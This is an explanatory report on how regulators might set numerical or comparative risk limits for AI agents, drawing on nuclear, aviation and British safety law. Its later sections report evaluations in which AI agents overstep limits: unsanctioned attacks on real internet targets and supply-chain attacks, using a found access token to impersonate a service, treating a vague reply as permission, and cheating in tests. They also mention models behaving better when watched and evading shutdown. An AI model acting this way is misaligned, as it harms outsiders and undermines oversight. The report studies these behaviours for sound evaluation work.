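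Even a strict enough limit can fail to prevent accidents if a manufacturer wrongly judges that it doesn't apply, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor reading caused a flight-control system to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had classified unintended activation of the system as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore never applied to it.

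### Britain's three bands

British regulators defined a range of risk between what they would forbid and what they would largely ignore. In 1987 the inspector who had led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish its views on tolerable risk. The HSE did so in 1988 in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, and later extended the approach to other industries.

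The HSE's framework has three bands:

| Band | Yearly risk of death to an individual | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above about 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and about 1 in 1 million | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in 1 million | Maintain the precautions, usually without detailed proof |

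The HSE chose these figures by comparing them with risks people already face. The limit for workers was roughly the risk in the most dangerous established jobs, such as deep-sea fishing. The limit for the public was ten times lower, because people living near a factory get less benefit from it and have less choice about the risk. A "tolerable" risk is one that society will live with in return for some benefit, provided that the company keeps trying to reduce it.

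The duty to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is older than numerical safety targets. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal decided that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose a machine guard would cut the yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10 workers over 20 years, preventing 0.02 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth £1 million, about the figure the HSE used in 2001, the benefit is £20,000. A guard that cost £50,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the employer would probably still have to buy it, because a cost 2.5 times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. If the guard cost £2 million, or 100 times the benefit, the employer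 could refuse. The HSE has not set the ratio of cost to benefit at which the duty ends.

Unlike a simple pass mark, ALARP gives a company a reason to keep improving after it has passed. If the limit were 1 overstep in 100 tasks, a developer whose agent overstepped in 1 of every 1,000 would still have to add a cheap safeguard that halved the rate. But ALARP brings back some of the vagueness that numbers are supposed to remove, since people can disagree about what is grossly disproportionate. Britain limits this problem by relying on established good practice in most cases, so a small factory does not have to do the calculation for every ladder.

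The HSE also went further than the NRC on accidents that kill many people. In 2001 it proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency was above 1 in 5,000 a year. California's SB 53 uses almost the same number of victims to define catastrophic harm but sets no limit on its likelihood.

### Where the numbers sit

All three systems kept vague words in binding law. American reactors must provide "adequate protection", British employers must do what is "reasonably practicable", and aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". The numbers are in policy statements and guidance, which regulators can interpret and revise more easily than a statute. Legislators who cannot agree on a number for AI could still tell a regulator to publish one.

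The numbers were useful because engineers could estimate whether a machine met them. A reactor or an aircraft has a fixed design and a limited job, and its makers control most changes to it. Engineers know many of the ways it can fail, such as a cracked pipe, a stuck valve or a generator that does not start. Physical models describe what happens after such a failure. Years of operation provide failure rates for the parts, even when the whole system has never had a catastrophe.

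AI agents meet these conditions only partly, because their developers cannot list every situation an agent will face and have no reliable model of how small oversteps lead to disasters. The software around the agent is closer to ordinary engineering. For example, a payment system that rejects any transfer without a manager's code has a limited job and known ways of failing, so a regulator could probably set a demanding target for it well before setting one for the agent.

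Even in nuclear power, the numbers covered plant design much better than plant operation. Most calculations dealt mainly with design, so in 1987 the advisory committee wanted to add a target for how well people operated a plant to those for core damage and containment. It considered this third target essential but could not say what it should be. In 1990 the Commission agreed that good operation was vital to safety and that nobody could quantify it in the same way.

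### Nuclear power was new too

AI's newness alone does not rule out numerical goals. When the NRC's advisers proposed theirs in 1980, American commercial reactors had run for only several hundred reactor-years, far too few to confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000. The reliability of the five-year-old Reactor Safety Study was also in dispute. In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis had supported the study's method but found that it greatly understated the uncertainty in its results.

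The NRC could choose a goal anyway because choosing a number and checking it require different evidence. The Commission needed death statistics and a judgement about fairness, but no record of meltdowns, to decide that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk. A legislature could likewise decide what yearly chance of 50 deaths from AI it would accept before anyone could measure how close a particular model came to that limit.

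Checking whether a reactor met a numerical safety goal was harder than setting the goal. Nuclear analysts had few accidents to study, but they had failure records for many kinds of equipment and understood well how a reactor loses its cooling. They could use this knowledge to estimate the risk of an accident, argue about each part of the estimate, and improve it as more operating data came in. AI researchers cannot yet do this for most of the disasters that worry legislators, so a number chosen for AI today would be much harder to enforce.

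The NRC did not treat its numbers as fully enforceable. It used them to ask whether its rules were strict enough, while containment buildings, backup cooling and inspections protected the public. An AI regulator could use a provisional number the same way, but would have far fewer established rules to test against it than nuclear regulators, who had already spent three decades writing theirs.

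## How much AI risk is acceptable, and can a comparison stand in for a number?

Experts disagree about whether regulators should set a numerical limit on AI risk while the risk is still so hard to measure. Some researchers want developers to prove that a model's risk stays below a stated level. Companies mostly reply that nobody can estimate the risk well enough yet, and many instead ask whether a new model is more dangerous than something that already exists, which is easier to answer.

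### A mathematical guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most demanding proposal, that developers provide a quantitative guarantee. This needs three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

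For the invoice agent, the world model would cover the mailbox, the accounts and the login pages. The specification would rule out any login that the system's owner has not authorised. The verifier might prove that the agent breaks this rule in fewer than 1 in a million tasks. But if the designers of the world model forgot that old emails can contain passwords, even a flawless proof could leave the customer's system at risk. Dalrymple and colleagues describe weaker and stronger versions of all three parts, so a regulator could accept something less than a full proof, but she would still have to decide whether 1 in a million is low enough.

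Max Tegmark, a co-author, later asked companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they would lose control of a very powerful AI. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly accepted the first atomic bomb test after hearing that the chance of it igniting the atmosphere was below about 1 in 3 million.

*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget", which limits how much risk each component of an AI system may contribute, much as aviation regulators divide a total risk limit among possible failures. It defines risk as expected harm, which analysts calculate by multiplying the probability of each harmful outcome by its severity and adding up the results. This puts all harms on one scale, but it treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people as equal to one certain death. A legislature that worries mainly about catastrophes would probably want a separate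 limit for them.

### Why companies say they cannot supply the number

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accepts that risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society, but its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes them as hard to use for now. Unlike aviation regulators, AI developers have little historical data. They may also face new kinds of failure, and they cannot easily model how people and institutions will respond to a new system. The Forum therefore prefers capability thresholds as a compromise.

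Its members have an interest in this conclusion because they would have to obey any limit, but people outside the industry see similar problems. In February 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, brought AI companies together with experts from nuclear power and aviation. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants also thought it would be hard to set nuclear-style numbers for frontier AI, and warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgement behind it.

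The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, notes in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that in mature fields, the system under assessment cannot actively subvert the assessment. An AI model might do so by behaving more safely when it is being watched, which a reactor cannot do.

MIRI and the Forum agree that risk estimates are poor, but they draw opposite conclusions. The Forum uses capability thresholds to decide what can go ahead while the estimates are uncertain. MIRI thinks the companies' plans fall short of what a mature field would demand before going ahead. They therefore disagree partly about who should bear the consequences of not knowing the risk. An aircraft maker that cannot estimate how often its controls will fail may not carry passengers, whereas an AI developer in the same position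 can usually release its model.

### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they directly state how much risk is too much. Risk thresholds also make different dangers comparable. A company with one capability threshold for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons cannot tell which allows more harm, so it may spend its safety budget in the wrong place. Managers who set a limit in advance will also find it harder to talk themselves into releasing a model that has already cost a lot of money.

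The main drawback of risk thresholds is that risk is harder to evaluate reliably than capability. A bad estimate may be worse than none if it makes a guess look scientific. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release. They think risk thresholds should play a more direct part if estimates improve, and that regulators rather than companies should ultimately set them.

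A made-up example shows how to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands of people. Analysts estimate that five groups attempt such an attack each year, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly risk without AI is then about 5 in 100,000. The limit allows another 10 in 100,000, for a total of 15 in 100,000, which is three times the risk without AI. The capability threshold is therefore the ability to triple each group's chance of success.

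If there are really 50 such groups, the risk without AI is 50 in 100,000 and the limit lets it rise only to 60, so the developer would have to stop at a model that improves an attacker's chances by 20%. Analysts could easily be wrong by a factor of ten about the number of groups, so a capability threshold derived from a risk threshold is not much more certain than the risk estimate behind it. But an outsider can see from the calculation which assumption to dispute, which she can't do when a company simply announces a capability threshold.

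Researchers have made these calculations more systematic since 2024. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) splits a scenario into steps. It uses historical rates, case studies and expert review to estimate each step as it would be without language models, then estimates how much the models would add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to phishing, data theft, ransomware attacks on small firms and other crimes. It links the steps in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each step depends on what happened before it.

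This method suits cybercrime because there are plenty of records of past crimes. But scenarios in which an AI system escapes its developer's control have no baseline without AI, as the 2025 methodology acknowledges.

Company policies have developed more slowly than the methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% for defining risk tolerances that outsiders could verify. Ziosi and colleagues also found that developers often leave out a safety margin for uncertainty, although the EU's Code of Practice asks for one.

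### Whom experts want to decide

Schuett also helped run a survey that measured how widely other experts shared these views. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people from government, companies, universities and civil society, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The statements were grouped under 13 questions, such as what qualities thresholds should have, who should set them and what should happen when a model exceeds one.

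Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They also agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about release (1.22), but they were evenly balanced (0.00) on whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically stay off the market. They worried that companies might play down risks to stay under the limit (1.44) and that reliable methods for estimating risk do not exist (1.23).

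The statement that thresholds should be at least partly quantitative had only lukewarm support. It scored 0.62, and 32% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with it, a larger share than for any other statement. Koessler and colleagues' central advice, to base capability thresholds on risk thresholds, also had only mild support. Respondents from the private sector rated it much lower (−0.08) than everyone else did (0.70).

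Respondents did not clearly prefer any one way of choosing the number either. Expert opinion scored 0.63, the thresholds of other industries 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. Respondents were neutral about copying the level of risk people accept in everyday activities such as driving, but they liked a system close to Britain's three bands for industrial risk.

They had clearer views on who should decide:

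| Who should set thresholds? | Mean agreement (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

California, New York and Illinois have chosen roughly the arrangement at the bottom of the table. None of the laws described earlier gives the decision to a panel like the one at the top. The experts disliked governments acting alone, but this does not quite contradict Koessler and colleagues, because a regulator could ask a panel for a recommendation and then adopt it.

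The survey did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that they are. It is also easier to agree that a threshold should be verifiable than to accept a specific threshold.

Only 45 people took part in a public consultation on the OECD's website from July to October 2024. Thirteen of them discussed risk thresholds, and one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Most of those who discussed thresholds based on computing power wanted other kinds of threshold as well.

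Polls suggest that the wider public tolerates little risk, but they don't show how little. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until someone has proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute chose the wording, and the answer doesn't specify what would count as proof. A regulator could use the survey as evidence that the public wants caution, but not to choose between risk limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000.

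### At least as safe as what?

Since choosing a number is so hard, a regulator might prefer to ask whether a new system is at least as safe as an old one. European transport regulators do this under a principle known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that the principle requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The designers of a new metro line only have to show that it is at least as safe as the best comparable lines, so nobody has to decide how many passenger deaths are acceptable. Each safer line then raises the standard for the next.

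"Globally" means "overall", so a driverless train may bring new risks from software if it removes at least as much risk from human error. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar principle in general risk management, in which reducing one risk can make up for increasing another. This trade-off works fairly well on a railway, where the same passengers bear both risks. It would be harder to defend for the invoice agent, which might save its employer from fraud while exposing customers to break-ins.

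Comparison is also attractive when nobody knows how safe the old system is. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) observes that organisations often lack reliable records for long-standing processes that people consider safe by convention. The correct answers may take years to emerge or cost too much to find. The paper proposes assessing how the new AI system differs from the process it would replace. A company could give the same hundred unpaid invoices to an agent and to its accounts clerk, and examine the cases where the two behave differently, without first working out how often either does harm.

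### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has written a comparison into law for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles, which officials must consider when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without them.

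The strictness of the comparison depends on the choice of driver. The Law Commissions, official bodies whose work led to the Act, consulted on three options in 2020: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The second option would have been far stricter than the first. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car could beat it while making mistakes that a sober, attentive person would not. A regulator who picks one of these options has judged how much risk is acceptable, even without writing down a probability.

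British law already uses almost the same phrase to define careless driving, so courts have long experience of applying it to particular manoeuvres. A judge does not need accident rates to decide that a careful driver would have slowed down for a child near the kerb. This makes the standard more definite than "reasonable and proper" was in Montana, although judges could still disagree about a difficult case.

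Turning it into a statistic is much harder. About one person dies on British roads for every 200 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that a self-driving fleet is no worse than that, an inspector would need to see about 600 million miles without a death. Even this would compare the fleet with all drivers, because official statistics do not record deaths per mile for careful and competent drivers alone. In June 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the Statement should contain and how to understand and assess the standard. It has aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

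The Act's second aim covers a problem that comparing accident rates would miss. If self-driving taxis are as safe per mile as careful drivers but so cheap that people travel twice as far, total deaths could rise. A rule for AI agents would need a similar aim, since an agent can handle far more invoices than a clerk.

A regulator could still borrow the British idea and require agents to behave at least as well as a careful and competent clerk. Most people would say that such a clerk does not log in to a customer's system with a password from an old email, so the standard would rule that out without a percentage. The standard is less useful for acts that have no close human equivalent, such as an agent copying itself to another computer to avoid being shut down.

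### Marginal risk in company policies

AI developers mainly make comparisons in terms of marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline. This makes sense because keeping a model off the market will protect very few people if it can only repeat instructions that anyone can find with a search engine. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. But it also reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

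Koessler and colleagues likewise think that marginal risk usually makes more sense for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. They add that developers should state the increase in absolute terms, because percentages can mislead. Suppose heart attacks kill 100,000 people a year and sharks kill 10. A 5% increase in each would mean 5,000 more heart attack deaths a year, but only one more shark death every two years.

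A comparison can show how much a model raises a risk, but it can't by itself show how much harm to expect. For example, an analyst who does not know how many groups are planning biological attacks may still be able to show that a model doubles each group's chance of success. To say how many extra deaths would result, she needs to know the number of groups.

The baseline is also unsettled. It could be a world without AI, the models available in a certain year, the company's own previous model or a competitor's. Williams and colleagues found that in October 2025 the safety frameworks of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, directly or by implication, to the risk from other companies' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to reduce its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones.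 OpenAI would first have to conclude that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Such a clause can be sensible in a few cases. If a terrorist can already get help from a competitor's model, OpenAI's stricter safeguards would make little difference, provided that the terrorist knows about the other model, can switch to it easily and gains nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions usually hold. A terrorist may have heard only of the most famous model, and two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone.

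The argument is weaker still for accidents. A chatbot that gives harmful medical advice hurts more people if more people use it, whatever its competitors do. For loss of control, each additional model is another chance for something to go wrong. If each model has a 1% chance of escaping control, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2% with two models (1 − 0.99<sup>2</sup>) and nearly 10% with ten.

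A company would also need to know a lot about its competitor's model, including safeguards that the competitor may keep secret. In 2025 Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed one of the company's capability thresholds, so it is unlikely to be more certain about a competitor's model.

Meta's 2025 framework counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies release models that could each enable the same attack, neither model is critical, because the attack could happen using the other. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would hold all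 the operators liable.

### How ten small increases add up

Comparisons with other recent models can also let risk grow without any single release looking alarming. Suppose a regulator approves a new model if it is no more than 10% riskier than the one before. The first model carries a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and every later release uses the full allowance. The second release after it already carries 21% more risk than the original, and by the eighth the risk has more than doubled. After ten releases it is

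1.1<sup>10</sup> ≈ 2.6

times the original, or about 2.6 in 10,000. All ten passed. Had the regulator compared each release with the original model, she would have stopped the second.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger using two baselines. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in the total risk from AI. It calls the practice a "slippery slope", particularly for open-weight models.

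GAMAB also uses a moving baseline, but it moves towards safety because designers have to match the best existing systems. When a company relaxes its safeguards to match a careless competitor, the baseline moves away from safety.

Even a rule that allows no increase at all might not stop the drift, because a regulator can only refuse increases that she can detect. Suppose one version of the invoice agent oversteps in 1% of tasks and the next in 1.1%, a 10% increase. In 1,000 trial tasks, she would expect 10 oversteps from the old version and 11 from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test, she would need roughly 160,000 tasks for each version.

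### Fixing the baseline

The simplest remedy is a fixed baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) contrasts marginal risk with static historical standards, which developers set at a particular time. A European railway standard, EN 50126, describes a German rule of this type, which a train manufacturer can't loosen by pointing to a more dangerous train. The rule takes the death rate of healthy teenagers, about 2 in 10,000 a year, as the lowest natural level of risk, and allows a new transport system to add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

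A fixed AI baseline would get harder to use as it aged. By 2026 criminals had been using language models for several years, so recent crime figures no longer show what crime would be like without the models. Analysts can use older figures, but internet use, software and criminals' methods have changed since then for other reasons. There is no baseline for loss of control, so a regulator would have to judge that risk in absolute terms or rely on a general rule about conduct.

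Disclosure takes less effort. The work on pre-AI and post-AI baselines recommends that developers say which one they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. An official who knew the baselines could at least tell when two companies reporting "no significant added risk" had made quite different comparisons, and might also notice if each had used the other's latest model as its baseline.

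A company that insists on comparing itself with competitors could accept conditions on lowering its safeguards. In its framework, OpenAI promised to announce any reduction, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. If every company followed the same rule, none could have weaker safeguards than the least careful developer, but that developer would still determine how far the others could lower theirs.

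Developers may also need to repeat a comparison after release. An open-weight model that looked no worse than its rivals at release can become more dangerous when someone retrains it to remove its safety features. The 2026 framework for open-weight models therefore recommends explicit triggers for a new evaluation. These triggers would reveal a problem sooner, although a developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

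None of these measures limits the combined risk from all companies, and Williams and colleagues point out that drift is more likely if no regulator or other body monitors the total. A regulator could add a ceiling to the comparison, for example by allowing each release to be up to 10% riskier than the last but never more than 20% riskier than the models of 2023. In the example above, that would block the second release. With several developers, she would also have to decide how to divide the allowance among them, since ten models that each add 20% could together add far more than 20%.

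She would have to defend the 20%, though she could do so without knowing the exact probability of a catastrophe in 2023, which makes it an easier number to choose than 1 in 10,000. But if the models of 2023 were already too dangerous, or much safer than anyone needed, a ceiling based on them would be wrong.

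## How is a vague objective turned into a test?

Even when a regulator knows roughly how much overstepping she will accept, two honest testers may count oversteps differently. One might record every login that an agent attempts, and the other only the logins that succeed. Decision analysts, social scientists and risk managers have each developed a procedure for turning a broad objective into a number that other people can reproduce.

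### Finding something to count

In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney starts by separating ends from means. He asks an official why an objective matters, and keeps asking why until the official can only answer that it simply does. For example, "Agents should log their actions" matters because logs help people catch oversteps, and oversteps matter because they can harm people who never agreed to the risk. Logging is therefore a means to the end of preventing that harm. Keeney then splits the end into parts until each is narrow enough to measure.

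Keeney calls a measure of an objective an attribute. A natural attribute is one that people already use, such as deaths for safety or dollars for cost. A constructed attribute is a scale built for the purpose, such as the Apgar score, which doctors use to rate a newborn's condition by adding up marks for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour. A proxy attribute measures something connected to the objective, such as ambulance response times when the objective is to save lives. Keeney treats proxies as a last resort, because a city can halve its response times without saving any more lives.

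For the invoice agent, a natural attribute would be the money customers lose when the agent enters their systems, but trials can't measure that because they have no real customers. A constructed scale is more practical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one that grades bad behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as switching off a monitoring system. A proxy might be how often the agent searches for passwords.

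Software engineers developed a similar method because they were collecting too many numbers. In the 1980s Victor Basili of the University of Maryland and his colleagues, who worked with NASA, devised the Goal-Question-Metric method. The user writes a goal, lists the questions that would show whether it has been met, and collects only the data that answer them. The goal must also name a viewpoint. From the employer's viewpoint, a login that settles an invoice query might count as good work, so a regulator would write something like this:

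- Goal: assess whether the agent respects limits on access, from the viewpoint of the customer whose system it might enter.
- Question: how often does it try to enter a system that nobody has opened to it? Metric: the share of tasks with at least one attempt.
- Question: does it stop when something blocks it? Metric: the share of blocked attempts that it follows with another.
- Question: does it own up? Metric: the share of attempts that appear in its final report.

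The method keeps a tester from gathering unneeded data. It helps much less with defining the terms in the questions, and people could disagree at length about what "opened to it" means.

### Defining the word before measuring it

Two political scientists can give the same country different democracy scores for the same year because one counts only elections while the other also counts a free press. In 2001 Robert Adcock and David Collier set out four levels for organising such disputes. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is a researcher's explicit definition. Indicators are the procedures for applying that definition to real cases, and scores are the results. Researchers also work back up the levels, so a score that looks absurd may lead them to revise the indicator or the definition.

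Hanna Wallach and colleagues applied this scheme to AI in a 2025 paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They complain that AI evaluators tend to jump from the background concept straight to the indicator. Someone wants to measure "reasoning" or "fairness", writes a few hundred test questions, and reports a score without defining the word. People who dislike the score then can't tell whether they object to the definition or the questions. Writing the definition down also lets lawyers, customers and other outsiders challenge it without reading code.

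A small change in definition can change a score considerably. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models cheat in its hacking exercises. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), a model cheats if it pursues its goal by going out of scope or doing something the rules expressly forbid, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6% of tests. If AISI counted only expressly forbidden actions, the same records could give a lower figure, even though the model would be no safer.

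### Pairing a danger with its control

The risk-management route, described in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues think regulators should ideally set it. Analysts then work out, step by step, how harm could happen and pick two kinds of measurement. Key risk indicators measure how dangerous the model is, and key control indicators measure how well the safeguards work.

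Campos and colleagues give a fictional example that pairs a model's test score with a level of control its developer must reach. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, its developer must reach level 3 on a scale of security against theft. That keeps the yearly chance of causing $500 million in damage below 1%. A developer that cannot reach the required level must stop development until it can.

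The arithmetic is easy to see with the invoice agent. Let *a* be the share of tasks in which the agent attempts an unauthorised login, *c* the share of those attempts that the controls stop, and *t* the tolerated rate of successful ones. Then

*a* × (1 − *c*) ≤ *t*.

Suppose the regulator tolerates one successful login per million tasks. If the agent tries to log in during 1 task out of 1,000, the controls must stop 99.9% of attempts. If a new version tries in 1 task out of 100, they must stop 99.99%. Any two of the tolerated success rate, the attempt rate, and the share of attempts stopped determine the third.

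A pair like this stops a developer from presenting either a well-behaved agent or strong security barriers as enough on its own. The regulator also has to decide whose barriers count. She should probably count only those the developer runs itself, because it doesn't control its customers' security.

Justifying the numbers is the hard part. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts, for example by asking which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large company rose by 10 percentage points. They acknowledge that linking a test score to a quantity of harm is still difficult. The link is much more direct for the invoice agent, because an unauthorised login is already close to the harm.

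### Whose permission counts?

The three methods together suggest how to test whether an agent stays within what it was authorised to do. The first step is to define "authorised". AISI learned in July 2026 that leaving out part of the definition can have serious consequences. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs, according to AISI, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

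AISI had meant the agents to attack only a simulated network. The instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. But AISI had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and nobody had explicitly told them how they could and could not use it (OpenAI, 2026). AISI named this gap as a possible cause.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model's behaviour changes when its instructions define the scope of a task more clearly. A supply-chain attack inserts harmful code into software that other people use. In simulated exercises chosen because they often provoked such behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra acted against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49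 runs.

A definition for the invoice agent therefore has to cover actions that nobody has explicitly allowed or forbidden. One version is: *an action is authorised only if someone entitled to control the system or data has allowed it for this task; all other actions are unauthorised.* The employee who typed the instruction then can't approve entry to a customer's system, because only the customer controls it. A blocked attempt still counts as an unauthorised action, but the tester should record it separately from a successful one.

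The definition also has to specify what counts as permission. In the same set of difficult exercises, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. An automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. The reply would not count as permission, because it didn't mention the action or come from anyone entitled to approve it. A human clerk might well misread the same reply from a manager, which is a good reason to include vague replies in the test.

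Regulators could score agents separately on instructions with explicit limits and on the loosely worded instructions that busy people actually give. The first score would show whether an agent obeys stated limits, and the second whether it also guesses sensibly what the limits are when the wording is loose. Averaging the two would hide which problem an agent has.

### How an agent can go too far

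The next step is to list the ways an agent can violate the definition. The categories below are partly based on those OpenAI uses in its tests. The severity scale is a constructed attribute of the kind Keeney describes.

| Overstep | What the invoice agent might do | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a closed system | Log in to a customer's system with a password from an old email | Serious |
| Getting round a refusal | Split a blocked payment into two smaller ones | Serious |
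| Deceiving an outsider | Write to a customer's bank as if it were the finance director | Serious |
| Taking more access than it needs | Read the payroll folder while looking for an invoice | Minor, unless it copies anything |
| Passing on power | Give a helper agent the whole mailbox | Minor, unless the helper misuses it |
| Concealment | Leave any of these out of its report | Makes a minor overstep serious |

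OpenAI found cases similar to some of these when it simulated Astra doing OpenAI employees' work. One user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra looked in a running service's settings, found a secret access token, and used it to read workplace messages as if it were that service. Another user asked for a helper to monitor code checks every hour, and Astra gave the helper far wider powers than the job needed.

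A list built from known cases will miss new ones. AISI based its September test on earlier incidents and considers this a useful method, but it also called detecting novel failures an urgent open question, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The regulator could add a catch-all category for anything unauthorised that fits no other row, and ask people to check a sample of the records for such cases.

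### Choosing the scenarios

Testers can choose hard scenarios or typical ones, and the choice may affect the score more than anything else they do. AISI chose hard ones for its September test. A model wrote 100 scenarios, each a difficult hacking exercise. In each one, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The testers ran each scenario five times, with other models simulating the tools and the outside world.

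Astra carried an attack through to the end in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. These figures come with several conditions:

- The testers had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block harmful hacking, and which would probably have stopped much of this.
- The prompt that generated the scenarios included guidance on what was likely to elicit the behaviour.
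- Some runs reached their limit while the model was still trying to get past an early obstacle, so longer runs might have produced higher figures.
- GPT-5.5 faced fewer of the scenarios than the other two.
- Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and Souly and colleagues think this may have driven some of its behaviour.

The 29.2% figure comes from an unusually tempting exercise in which Astra ran without its usual safeguards, so it would be a bad estimate of how often a customer's agent misbehaves.

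OpenAI tried to measure something closer to that. It had Astra redo, in a simulation, the last step of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had previously given to coding agents. A monitoring model flagged behaviour at severity 3 or above in 34 of them (0.063%). Astra can therefore have a rate of 29.2% in one test and 0.063% in another, and both figures can be correct.

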